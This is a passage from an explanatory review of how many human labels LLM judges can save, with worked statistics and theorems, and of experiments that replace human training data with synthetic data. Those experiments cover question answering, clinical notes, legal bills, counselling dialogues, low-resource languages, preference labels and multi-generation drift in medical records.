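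The last column uses a formula from Kim (2026), *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, for the number of human labels needed when the judge grades a limited number of items. In one of Kim's examples, a study would need 200 human reviews without a judge, and the squared correlation is 0.7. With 2,000 judged items, the study needs 65 reviews, and judging more items cannot bring that below 60. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests a squared correlation of at least 0.4 as a rule of thumb for when a judge is worth using. In its simulations, adding a judge at that level had about the same effect as having 1.5 times as many human labels.

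Developers usually report how often a judge agrees with people, but agreement is a poor guide to how many labels the judge can save. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can agree with people often, be unbiased on average and still be useless. Suppose 90% of summaries are acceptable and the judge passes a random 90% of all summaries. It agrees with the clinicians 82% of the time, but its verdicts are uncorrelated with theirs, so it saves no labels.

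Disagreement among experts also limits the correlation. At best, a judge can predict how likely an expert is to approve of an answer, but not how a particular expert will decide when experts differ. In *GDPval*, experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. If verdicts split evenly between the two sides and the experts' individual quirks are independent, two experts' verdicts have a correlation of 0.42. This is also the highest *squared* correlation any judge could reach with a single expert. Even a perfect model of expert opinion would therefore leave 232 of 400 labels to buy.

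### A judge no better than the model it grades

Developers most need evaluation for their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues proved a limit for this case. Their theorem concerns pass-or-fail verdicts. Let $b$ be the share of the model's answers that are truly good, and $a$ the share of answers on which the judge's verdict matches the true one. If

$$0.5 \le a \le b,$$

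then $\rho^2 \le 1/2$, so the judge can save at most half the labels.

The condition $a \le b$ means that the judge is no better at grading than the model is at the task. Dorner and colleagues also proved that no unbiased method can beat prediction-powered inference with the best weight, provided people label randomly chosen items and the method uses only the verdicts. The limit therefore applies to every such method.

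An example shows why the limit is so low. Out of 100 summaries, 80 are good and 20 are bad, and the judge also makes 20 mistakes. The most useful judge with that many mistakes rejects all 20 bad summaries and 20 good ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. The squared correlation is 0.375, so the hospital would still need 250 of its 400 labels. With any other split of the 20 mistakes between good and bad summaries, the hospital would need more.

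The proof first turns each verdict into a probability $R$, the share of truly good answers among all those that received the same verdict. In the example, $R$ is 1 after a pass and 0.5 after a rejection. This step can't lower the squared correlation. Since $R$ is an honest probability, its expected squared error is $E[R(1-R)]$. The true score has variance $b(1-b)$, so

$$\rho^2 \le 1-\frac{E[R(1-R)]}{b(1-b)}.$$

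Dorner and colleagues then show that if the judge errs at least as often as the model, $2E[R(1-R)]$ is at least $1-b$, the model's error rate. Substituting this gives

$$\rho^2 \le 1-\frac{1}{2b} \le \frac12.$$

The ceiling thus approaches one half only for a nearly perfect model, and it is lower for a weaker one.

In their experiments, the saving was usually below the theorem's limit. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which experts compare chatbots' answers. The best possible saving reached half only when leading models of 2024 judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. It stayed below half even in most cases where the judge was somewhat better than the model it judged. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving slightly. These models are now old, but the theorem depends on the judge's accuracy relative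 to the model's, so it still limits the saving from better judges if the models they grade have improved as much.

A model judge saves very few human labels if it makes the same mistakes as the model it grades. Suppose the judge grades two-option questions by answering them itself, and the model is right wherever the judge is. Whenever the model is wrong, the judge has chosen the same wrong option and passes it, so every answer the judge rejects is correct. Such a judge can save at most 11% of the labels. Its uncorrected scores would also rank models in reverse order. If the judge is right 80% of the time, it gives a model with 85% true accuracy a score of 95%, and a model with 95% accuracy a score of 85%.

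### When the limit does not apply

If the judge makes only a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many errors as the model, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to $2/\varepsilon$. A judge that makes a tenth as many errors as the model could in principle cut 400 labels to 20. This helps developers who want to evaluate a small, cheap model with a large one. A judge can also have this advantage when grading is much easier than the task, for instance when a rubric breaks the judgement into simple checks.

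The theorem is also of little use for comparisons between two equally good models. Each wins about half the time, so $b$ is about 0.5, and any judge better than chance violates the condition $a \le b$. Disagreement among the experts is then probably the tighter limit.

Choosing which items people label can also help. If the hospital in the last example knew that its judge never passes a bad summary, it could send clinicians only the rejected ones, and 100 labels would give the same precision as 400 random ones. But clinicians would first have to check about 300 passed summaries and find no failures to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% are bad. A smaller gain that is easier to get comes from sending more human reviews to the kinds of question where the judge predicts human labels poorly. Kim calculates that this can cut the total number of reviews by up to 12.9% if the judge is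 very good on some kinds and very poor on others.

Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit covers any cheap substitute for the true verdict, including crowdworkers' labels. It also applies to a hospital that uses medical students in place of specialists.

### Known and bounded error rates

Another approach describes the judge by two error rates. Let $q_1$ be the share of good answers that it passes and $q_0$ the share of bad answers that it rejects. If it passes a share $\hat p$ of all answers, then, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out, the true share of good answers is estimated by

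$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

If a judge passes 90% of good summaries, rejects 80% of bad ones and passes 69% overall, then 70% of the summaries are good. This calculation divides by $q_0+q_1-1$, which is 0.7 here, so any error in the pass rate grows by a factor of 1.4. The factor is much larger for a judge close to guessing.

If the hospital knew both of the judge's error rates exactly, it could evaluate the model with no further human labels. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies how much is lost when those rates are instead estimated from a small set of human labels and the judge is used to test whether a model's failure rate is below some threshold.

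Their formulas show how much depends on those labels. Suppose the threshold is 25%, clinicians label 100 summaries, and the judge grades 10,000. The judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good summaries. With the usual 5% risk of certifying a bad model, the true failure rate at which a model has an even chance of passing the test is roughly:

- 18%, if the hospital uses only the 100 human labels
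- 19%, if it uses the judge and estimates the error rates from those labels
- 24%, if it knows the error rates exactly

So most of the benefit of a good judge disappears when the hospital has to estimate how good the judge is. About 98% of the remaining variance comes from the 100 human labels, so having the judge grade more summaries would hardly help. Prediction-powered inference would do slightly better here, at about 20%. Feng, Shen and colleagues accept this loss because the developer also learns from their method what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

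*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. This prevents wild estimates when labels are few, but it can bias the result if the true rates fall outside the range. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when items were also grouped by how confident the judge was. Dorner and colleagues' theorem does not cover the method because the method is not unbiased. Even so, the gains are modest, and the method still needs the human labels.

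### Biases that more verdicts cannot reveal

Some developers try to remove a judge's bias without any human labels. They often have the judge compare answers in pairs, and fit a model in which each answer's chance of winning depends on its quality and on a feature such as elaborate wording. Write $\theta_i$ for the quality of answer $i$, $x_i$ for its elaborateness and $c$ for the judge's taste for elaboration. The judge's choice between answers $a$ and $b$ then depends on

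$$(\theta_a+c\,x_a)-(\theta_b+c\,x_b).$$

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that a judge's comparisons can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's bias. If every $\theta_i$ rises by $\delta x_i$ and $c$ falls by $\delta$, the predictions stay the same. For example, elaborate answers may win because they are better or because the judge is biased toward elaboration, and both explanations fit the comparisons equally well. In 48 sets of real verdicts, they found no information about how much each contributed, and 26 times as many comparisons added none.

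The "debiased" scores that software reports depend on an assumption, usually that an answer's quality is unrelated to how elaborate it is. Where this was roughly true, the correction raised the share of the best answers that the ranking found by 20 to 32 percentage points for five cheap judges that favoured elaborate answers. On two other benchmarks, where the assumption presumably failed, the correction made the results worse.

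Xu and colleagues propose two solutions. The developer can buy a few trusted human labels, ten or more in their tests, to check whether the correction brings the judge closer to people. Or, without any human labels, the developer can show the judge a plain and an elaborate version of the same content. Any preference between them must be a bias about style. But this method reveals only the biases that the developer thinks to test for.

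Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that judges with correlated errors can amount to only a few independent votes. If the errors of every pair of 32 judges have a correlation of 0.3, the standard formula makes the panel worth about three independent judges.

### Why a new model or task needs new labels

Dorner and colleagues note that a judge's bias can vary widely between the models it judges, so the hospital has to estimate it again for each new model instead of reusing one correction. In the invented example below, the judge passes 90% of good summaries and rejects 80% of the old model's bad ones. The new model is better, but in the last row its remaining mistakes are also subtler, and the judge rejects only half of them.

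| Model | Truly good | Judge passes | Estimate with the old gap | Estimate with the old error rates | Labels needed in place of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70% | 69% | 70% | 70% | 208 |
| New, judge's error rates unchanged | 90% | 83% | 84% | 90% | 275 |
| New, subtler mistakes | 90% | 86% | 87% | 94% | 352 |

Even when the judge's error rates stay the same, the gap between judge and clinicians changes, because the new model writes more good summaries that the judge can reject by mistake. Correcting for the error rates fixes this, but the correction fails once the model makes different kinds of mistakes. The saving in human labels also shrinks from row to row. A judge that halves the human work for one model may be of little use for its successor, and the hospital would not learn this from the judge's verdicts.

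New tasks raise the same problem. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and model judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A correlation measured on surgical summaries may therefore be a poor guide to the correlation on psychiatric ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, estimated a judge's error rates from 164 pairs and applied those rates to 65,704 pairs. It lists as a limitation the assumption that the rates are the same throughout.

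Measuring the correlation takes human labels too. Suppose the hospital labels 50 summaries in a pilot study and finds a correlation of 0.7. The true value could plausibly be between 0.52 and 0.82, so the full study might need between 132 and 290 labels. If the hospital collects too few, prediction-powered inference still gives a valid estimate, but with a wider margin of error than planned.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of human labels needed to measure a judge's reliability by 32.5% across 15 datasets, and saved $1,041.67 in one medical case. The method draws 20 random subsets of the items and chooses the one on which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. People then label that subset. This relies on the chosen subset also being typical of how the judge agrees with people.

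## Experiments that replace human data with synthetic data once

The most direct test of whether synthetic data can replace human data is to train one model on each and compare them. Researchers have done this in several fields, usually for a single generation, so their results don't measure any drift that builds up over repeated retraining.

### Fact verification and question answering

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, kept the size of the training set fixed and replaced human examples with synthetic ones in steps. They used four datasets for each of two tasks: fact verification, in which a model decides whether a passage supports a claim, and question answering, in which it answers a question about a passage.

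For every human example, the language model GPT-3.5 received the same passage and three human examples to imitate, and wrote a new claim or a new question and answer. The 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3 was then fine-tuned on each mixture and tested on human data. The table gives the question-answering scores in BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences an answer shares with the reference answer.

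| Dataset | All human | 50% synthetic | 90% synthetic | All synthetic | Gain from 125 human examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 47.9 | 38.7 | 44.5 | 18.2 | 19.3 |
| FairyTaleQA (children's stories) | 39.3 | 39.2 | 38.1 | 30.1 | 8.6 |
| QAConv (emails and discussions) | 35.1 | 33.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 2.1 |
| ROPES (applying a principle to a new case) | 67.0 | 63.1 | 71.0 | 62.1 | 9.9 |

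On almost all eight datasets, performance fell only slightly until 90% of the data were synthetic, and then it dropped. On ROPES, the 90% synthetic mixture beat the all-human data, but this may be chance, because scores on that dataset varied by several points between runs with the same mixture. The last column comes from a second experiment with 5,000 training examples. It shows the increase in average score over three runs when 125 of the examples were human rather than none.

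The pattern also held when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the data, and when the fine-tuned model had from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. It held for fact verification in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian, although the drop occurred at a different share of synthetic data in each language. The results were much less stable with only 1,000 training examples.

Another experiment by Ashok and May suggests why so few human examples made such a difference. They trained models on two fact-verification datasets and tested them on a third. Accuracy still fell by 6 to 7 percentage points in total as the synthetic share rose, but it fell steadily, without a sudden drop at the end. The last few human examples therefore had an outsized effect only when they came from the same dataset as the test. Much of what the models learned from them was probably that dataset's conventions, such as answer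 length. GPT-3.5 wrote longer questions and answers than people did and stayed closer to the wording of the passage.

The steady decline is harder to explain by conventions, so the model must also have learned something more general from the human data. If the same is true of discharge summaries, a model might learn the hospital's house style from a hundred or so real ones, but it would need many more to learn clinical judgement.

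Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples it takes to match a few human ones. They trained models on synthetic datasets of different sizes $x$ and fitted a curve to the scores:

$$y = a_0 + a_1\log x.$$

Ashok and May next added 200 human examples to a synthetic dataset and measured the new score. They then used the curve of score against synthetic dataset size to estimate how many extra synthetic examples would achieve the same score. The median estimate was about 16,900 for WANLI, a fact-verification dataset, 6,000 for ROPES and 36,900 for FairyTaleQA. It was only 237 for FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles, because more data of either kind soon stopped helping. The FairyTaleQA estimates varied widely, with a mean of about 282,000. Ashok and May interpret these estimates as a sign that human data may allow performance that synthetic data alone can't reach, rather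 than as literal quantities.

On WANLI, one human example was worth about 85 synthetic ones, so human data would be the better buy only if each example cost less than 85 times as much as a synthetic one. If a human example costs $1 and a synthetic one costs a tenth of a cent, 200 human examples cost $200, while the 17,000 synthetic examples that match them cost $17. A high exchange rate alone therefore doesn't make human data economical. The case for buying human data is stronger when adding synthetic data no longer improves the score and no amount of it will match the score reached with human data.

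The set-up favoured synthetic data in some ways. By default, about 90% of the claims GPT-3.5 wrote were true, compared with between 33% and 60% in the original datasets, so Ashok and May told it whether to write true or false claims. A developer with no human data wouldn't know what proportion to aim for. On the other hand, some of the "human" data were partly synthetic. In WANLI, crowdworkers had revised and labelled examples that GPT-3 wrote.

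Both tasks also have an answer key, and the correct output is a label or a short answer based on a passage the model can see. A discharge summary is much longer, and omitting a fact can be as serious as misstating one. The curve may well have a similar shape for such work, but there is no reason to expect the drop at 90%.

### Clinical notes

The closest medical counterpart is *Embedding-Driven Diversity Sampling to Improve Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), in which Lopez, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues trained a small language model to tell whether a chest X-ray report mentions a given condition, such as pneumonia. They began with 50 real reports and added up to 375 more, either real or synthetic. A clinician labelled the 200 test reports for each of five conditions.

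Lopez and colleagues generated the synthetic reports in three ways. In the first, they gave the generator examples from 50 real reports chosen to be as varied as possible. They chose these by sorting 5,000 reports into 50 clusters by content and taking one from the middle of each. In the second, they took the examples from 50 real reports chosen at random, and in the third they gave the generator no examples. The table shows AUROC, the chance that the trained model ranks a report with the condition above one without it.

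| Added reports | Synthetic reports a clinician recognised | Added reports needed for an AUROC of 0.85 | AUROC with 375 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 100 | 0.98 |
| Synthetic, varied examples | 52% | 112 | 0.94 |
| Synthetic, random examples | 56% | 177 | 0.88 |
| Synthetic, no examples | 96% | 176 | 0.90 |

Lopez and colleagues calculate from the third column that a synthetic report based on varied examples is worth 0.9 of a real one, but that figure applies to a fairly easy target. With all 375 reports added, the model trained on real reports ranked 2% of pairs wrongly, and the one trained on the best synthetic reports ranked 6% wrongly. Some of the advantage of varied examples may come from the real reports, because each model also trained on the 50 real reports that the generator had imitated, and a varied 50 is probably a better starting set than a random 50.

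Realism was a poor guide to usefulness. The clinician could hardly distinguish the reports based on random examples from real ones, but they were no more useful for training than reports that the clinician identified as synthetic almost every time.

The experiment also provides little evidence about replacing clinicians' judgement. A language model labelled the added real reports as well as the 50 varied examples, so the experiment compared real and synthetic *text*, both with machine labels. Only the test set had labels from a clinician.

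Synthetic clinical text does worst on rare details. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three small language models rewrite millions of hospital notes. They then trained one set of models on the original notes and another on the rewritten ones. Both did about equally well at predicting deaths in hospital, readmissions within 30 days and the billing group of a stay. But in assigning detailed diagnosis codes from a set of about 8,000, the models trained on rewritten notes scored 4–10% lower on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned codes.

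The loss of facts in rewriting seems to explain most of the gap in diagnosis coding. Liu and colleagues used another language model to check the facts, and found that Llama-3.1 kept only 31% of them when it rewrote notes of more than 2,000 words. When it rewrote the notes in pieces of about 150 words, it kept 79%, and most of the gap disappeared. But the share of its statements that the original note supported fell from 90% to 87%, because the model saw each piece without its context and sometimes guessed at what was missing. Among other errors, the models mistook blood pressure readings for breathing rates.

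A developer who looked only at the three coarser tasks would have concluded that nothing was lost. Even those results don't show that a hospital could do without human notes, because every synthetic note was a rewritten human one. The models trained on rewritten notes were also tested on rewritten notes, so their scores don't show how well they would do on real ones. A separate experiment added rewritten notes to the human ones instead of replacing them, and this helped with rare diagnosis codes.

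### Law and counselling

*Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021), an older legal study, separates human and synthetic data more cleanly. Kim, Griggs and colleagues trained models to judge how closely two subsections of bills in the US Congress are related, on a five-step scale from unrelated to identical. Nine trained annotators labelled the human pairs, and simple editing rules, rather than a language model, produced the synthetic pairs. To make a "related" pair, for instance, a program changed 20–40% of a subsection by deleting phrases and inserting others from elsewhere, and swapped a few words.

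Rule-based synthetic data could replace more than half of the human labels, but not all of them. The best model reached an F1 of 64.0 with 10,000 synthetic pairs, 76.8 with 3,305 human pairs and 79.9 with both. On "partially related" pairs, where the annotators agreed least, it reached 17.7 with synthetic data alone and 45.5 with human data. But training on 1,500 human pairs and 100,000 synthetic ones gave better results than training on all 3,305 human pairs alone.

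Most legal work raises broader questions than whether two subsections overlap. For *CaseGen* (2025), three qualified legal experts graded case documents written by language models and found them unsatisfactory. Training another model on such documents without correcting them would teach it the same faults. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a more modest use of synthetic data, adding synthetic revisions of contract clauses to a small labelled dataset. The developers chose their generator partly by how closely its revisions resembled real ones, but the X-ray results give some reason to distrust that criterion.

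In counselling, researchers have mostly compared synthetic texts with real ones, not the models trained on them. Real sessions are highly sensitive, so few transcripts are available. According to *Feel the Difference?* (2025), synthetic sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy are fluent and well structured, but emotions develop differently in them than in real sessions. *CounselTraj* (2026) found that synthetic dialogues are considerably shorter than role-plays with human counsellors, and that the human counsellors' behaviour varies more as a session goes on. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), a comparison of ten real, partly real and synthetic datasets, also concludes that synthetic dialogues miss the dynamics of human interaction. According to the paper, the synthetic datasets differ in their prompts, models and counselling methods all at once, so it is hard to tell what causes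 a particular flaw.

These differences are a reason for caution, but they don't show that a model trained on synthetic sessions would counsel people worse. Testing that requires a comparison model trained on real sessions. The usual substitute is a model trained on Psych8k, a dataset of real sessions that GPT-4 rewrote. *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025) uses Psych8k as its real-data baseline, but *MAGneT* (2025) counts it as synthetic. If a model trained on synthetic dialogues matches one trained on Psych8k, that doesn't show it would match one trained on the original sessions.

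### Languages with little written text

Generators are trained on far less text in some languages than in others, so comparisons across languages show how strongly synthetic data depend on the human text used to train the generator. Languages with little training text are called *low-resource*.

*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compared human and synthetic training examples for classifying texts in several languages. With up to 100 examples, the two gave similar results. With 400, human data were better by up to 10% in low- and medium-resource languages and up to 5% in high-resource ones, so a developer who ran only a small pilot would have missed this difference. Training on human data also failed less often and gave more consistent results.

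How the developer prompts the generator also matters. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (Anikina, Cegin and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods in 11 languages. Showing the generator a few human examples in the target language and having a model revise its output reduced the gap between synthetic and human data to as little as 5% in some settings.

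For tasks that require precise labels, a small, carefully human-annotated dataset still gave better results than a large synthetic one. *Does Synthetic Data Help Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages?* (2025) found this when testing how well models find the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Sometimes a model trained on a related language did well without any data in the target language, and further training on synthetic data could make it worse. But the synthetic data often gave better results than WikiANN, an existing dataset with known quality problems, so the best choice depends partly on what else is available.

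The clearest case for synthetic data is in translation. *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs* (2025) found that even noisy synthetic translations helped a great deal where developers had no other data. But synthetic data made one translation system worse for Macedonian and Ukrainian, the two languages in the study with the most existing resources. Similarly, in theory, filtering with a biased verifier improves a poor model and harms a good one.

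Someone who knows the language also has to check whether the generator can write it. In 8 of the 10 languages in *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025), at least one model's sentences averaged above 5 out of 7 for readability and naturalness. But nobody could predict which model would be best in a given language, so the researchers needed the ratings to choose one.

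### Labels and preferences

Models seem to replace people more easily when they only label existing material than when they write whole training examples, perhaps because the existing material still comes from the real world. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports an early test of whole examples, in which a classifier of positive and negative opinions reached 76% accuracy when trained on 6,000 sentences from GPT-3 and 88% when trained on 3,000 human-labelled sentences. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 did better than human annotators on four of five types of labelling task, at about a twentieth of the cost. The two tests used different tasks and models, so they don't measure the difference precisely.

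A preference is also a label on existing material. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) reported that models trained on AI preferences performed about as well as those trained on human preferences, which agrees with Lambert's reading of the academic work. Later researchers have tried to combine human and AI preferences by sending people only the pairs of answers that a model is likely to judge wrongly.

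Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used 161,000 pairs of chatbot answers and 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a second model to predict its labels. GPT-4o may have made a mistake if its label went against the pattern the second model had learned, or if that model predicted little difference between the two texts. People relabeled some of those pairs, the researchers retrained the second model with the corrections, and the process was repeated.

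They then trained a language model on the finished labels. The table shows how often a model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred the trained model's output to the same model's output before any preference training. A rate of 50% means the preference training made no difference.

| Source of the preference labels | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
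| GPT-4o, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, as people gave them | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human, after a model's corrections | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeting clearly beat random selection, and it even beat a full set of human labels. But the "human" labels in the second and third rows came from a set that had been partly changed using a model. The researchers trained the model on all the original human labels, then reversed the labels it disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels for chatbot answers and 20% of those for summaries. Whenever their method called for a human label, they used one from this corrected set.

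Each targeted label could therefore carry information from the entire human dataset. Real annotators would make more mistakes, especially on hard pairs, so a developer who bought only 6% of the labels would probably get worse results. Even 6% of the chatbot dataset is almost 10,000 labels.

GPT-4o's labels were nearly as good as the original human labels on both datasets. This suggests that AI and human preferences are about equally useful for ordinary chat and summaries, although neither set of labels helped much on the chatbot answers. The judge was also a model, so it may have undervalued qualities that people detect but models miss.

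Xu and colleagues also ran their procedure without any human labels. After five rounds, the second model's accuracy on chatbot answers was still about 75%. With targeted human labels, it rose to nearly 88%. This is consistent with the theory that such a loop needs a signal from outside.

Targeting could fail in a specialist field if the labelling model makes the same mistake everywhere. If it always picked the more reassuring of two letters to a patient, for example, the second model would learn this as a rule, and the wrong labels would look like the most reliable ones. Xu and colleagues have people check a few of the confident labels, fewer than one pair in a thousand. That would probably reveal a gross misunderstanding but could easily miss a subtle bias.

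### Survey respondents

Survey researchers want to measure people's answers, so a synthetic answer is useful only as a prediction of what someone would have said. Ashok and May cite Bisbee and others (2024), who found that language models gave unreliable results when used in place of respondents in political surveys.

A correct average is not enough to make such a survey reliable. Suppose half of a country's voters rate a politician at 20 out of 100 and the other half at 80. A model that answers 50 for every simulated voter gets the average right but shows no disagreement among voters.

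Ashok and May report that Li and others (2023) compared text-classification tasks and found synthetic training data less useful the more subjective the task was. One possible explanation is that generators tend to give the typical answer where people's answers legitimately differ.

### Whether the generator has already used the human data

When synthetic data match human data, the generator may be passing on what it learned from human work in the same field, or the task may need only general knowledge of language and the world. The first explanation gives a developer less reason to expect success in a new field or after professional standards change.

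Existing experiments mostly can't separate the two explanations. The larger gap in low-resource languages fits the first, since the generator had less human text to learn from. But the model trained on its output was probably weaker in those languages too. FairyTaleQA came out after GPT-3.5's training data ended, and replacing 90% of the human data there still reduced performance only slightly, so the generator did not need to have seen that dataset. Its training data no doubt included many other stories and comprehension exercises. The editing rules for congressional bills are a better example of the second explanation, because no generator had learned from annotators. But people who understood the five categories wrote the rules, which replaced only some of the labels.

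A decisive experiment would have to control what the generator has learned. A developer could train three generators that differ only in their exposure to one field. For discharge summaries, the first would train on all the available summaries and clinicians' feedback on them, the second on a tenth of that material, and the third on none of it. Other text would make up the difference, so that all three trained on the same amount. Each generator would then write the same number of summaries from the same patient records, without clinicians filtering them. The developer would train a new model on each generator's summaries and a fourth model on summaries written by clinicians. Clinicians would then grade the four models' output without knowing which model produced it.

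If the new models performed worse when their generators had less exposure to clinical work, the synthetic data would have been passing on earlier human work. If all three matched the model trained on clinicians' summaries, this task would not need human examples from the field. In either case, clinicians would still have to do the grading.

Removing every trace of a field from a general training set is difficult, since textbooks and web forums discuss clinical work too, and training three large generators is expensive. A cheaper version would use a professional standard that changed after an existing generator's training data ended, such as a new rule on what a discharge summary must contain. The developer would give the generator only the text of the rule, then train one model on its summaries and another on summaries by clinicians who had worked under the rule for some months. If the clinicians'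 summaries produced a better model, the difference would measure what they had learned in practice that the written rule left out.

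## Experiments that retrain on synthetic data over several generations

A model trained once on synthetic data may do almost as well as one trained on human data, but its output may still be poor training data for the next model. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical records in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. This matters in practice because hospitals already use language models to draft notes, and developers may later train new models on those notes.

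### Retraining on medical notes, X-ray reports and images

He and colleagues first fine-tuned a pretrained model on real records and had it write a synthetic dataset. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the synthetic records alone and had it write the next dataset. They did this for four generations. Because every generation started from the same pretrained model, any deterioration came from the data, not from longer training.

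The table shows the results for 790 clinical notes from several specialties. The last column gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real notes.

| Notes | Different words | Different medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 18,970 | 656 | 17 |
| Generation 1 | 18,258 | 464 | 81 |
| Generation 2 | 10,988 | 379 | 214 |
| Generation 3 | 7,494 | 303 | 440 |
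| Generation 4 | 5,850 | 222 | 787 |

The notes lost specialist language first. In one generation they lost 29% of their medical terms but only 4% of their words overall, so a check of general vocabulary would have missed most of the early damage.

In an experiment by He and colleagues with 216,307 chest X-ray reports, 95% of the fourth generation's reports followed one narrow template. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample they examined, though common diagnoses such as pneumonia still did.

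Drift sometimes made the text more varied. He and colleagues also retrained Qwen3-8B, a more recent 8-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 records of glaucoma patients. Its vocabulary more than tripled, from 11,195 words to 37,456, because the records filled up with irrelevant words. Terms for the types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. A developer who measured only variety would have mistaken these changes for an improvement.

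The models in those experiments wrote records without any patient information, which a hospital would provide. He et al. therefore had another model write discharge instructions from each patient's diagnoses and medications. Useful content, such as when to take a drug or come back for an appointment, still fell from 7.89 to 1.18 instances per 1,000 words.

Real X-ray images didn't prevent drift either. A model that wrote reports on 9,781 chest X-rays was given the same real images in every generation, and only the reports it was trained on were synthetic. By the fourth generation, fewer than 1% of its reports were unique. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" when the image showed a dangerous condition, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The later models reported about 95% of the images as normal, so the 40.3% is presumably a share of all reports, including those on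 healthy patients. The share would then be higher among patients with a dangerous condition.

Retraining an image generator on X-rays it had generated made its images less realistic with each generation. The share of male patients in the images also rose from 53% to 70%, and patients' ages clustered in the middle of the range.

Finally, two physicians edited discharge summaries for 25 patients until the text was clinically acceptable, without knowing which generation had produced it. They rewrote 56.8% of the text from the model trained on real data, 65.4% after one round of synthetic training, and an average of 87.6% after two and three rounds. Retraining made the summaries worse, but they were poor to begin with, so the experiment can't show how fast a good model would deteriorate.

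### Why a model's own output hides the damage

For a text of $N$ words $w_1,\dots,w_N$, perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each word on the basis of the words before it. (Strictly, the units are tokens.) A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among eight equally likely words. The lowest possible value is 1, for a model that predicts every word with certainty.

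Suppose a model writes "no acute findings" for every patient. It can predict its own reports almost perfectly, so its perplexity on them is close to 1. The problem appears only on a real report that describes a collapsed lung, because the model assigns those words a probability near zero. In one experiment on X-ray reports, He and colleagues measured a perplexity of 1.08 on the fourth generation's own output and 211.5 on real reports.

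A hospital could easily make this mistake. If it tested each new model on a random sample of last month's notes, and a model had drafted most of those, scores might improve as the models got worse. To avoid this, the hospital would need test notes that it knew people had written.

The average perplexity of 211.5 has a standard deviation of 209, so a few unusual reports may account for much of it. Perplexity also measures only how well a model predicts the wording of real reports, and a model that does this well can still miss a fracture.

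### Three remedies

He and colleagues tried to slow the drift by mixing in real reports, by generating more synthetic ones, and by filtering. They used GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, and 5,000 X-ray reports per generation, except where noted in the table.

| Training data | Perplexity on real reports | Different words in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Real reports only (the starting model) | about 5.4 | 6,025 or 3,611 |
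| Synthetic only | 211.5 | 62 |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real | 8.19 | 43 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.09 | 93 |

All rows but the first describe the fourth generation. (He and colleagues give two different figures for the starting vocabulary.)

Training on 25% real data removed nearly all the damage as measured by perplexity, and adding more real data helped little. Perplexity was 6.81 with 50% real data and 6.21 with 75%. However, the model trained on 25% real data used only 43 different words, fewer than the model trained on no real data.

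These results are compatible because predicting text and writing it are different tasks. A modest number of real reports is enough to keep a model from assigning near-zero probability to real wording, which would raise perplexity. But when the model writes, it favours the most probable phrases, and three quarters of its training reports contained little else. A developer who tracked only perplexity would have concluded that training on 25% real reports was enough.

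Mixing in real images also gave uneven results. When a quarter of the X-rays were real, the ages of the generated patients were as distorted as when none were. When three quarters were real, the distortion was about 26% smaller. The balance between men and women was closest to the original when half were real, but this may be chance.

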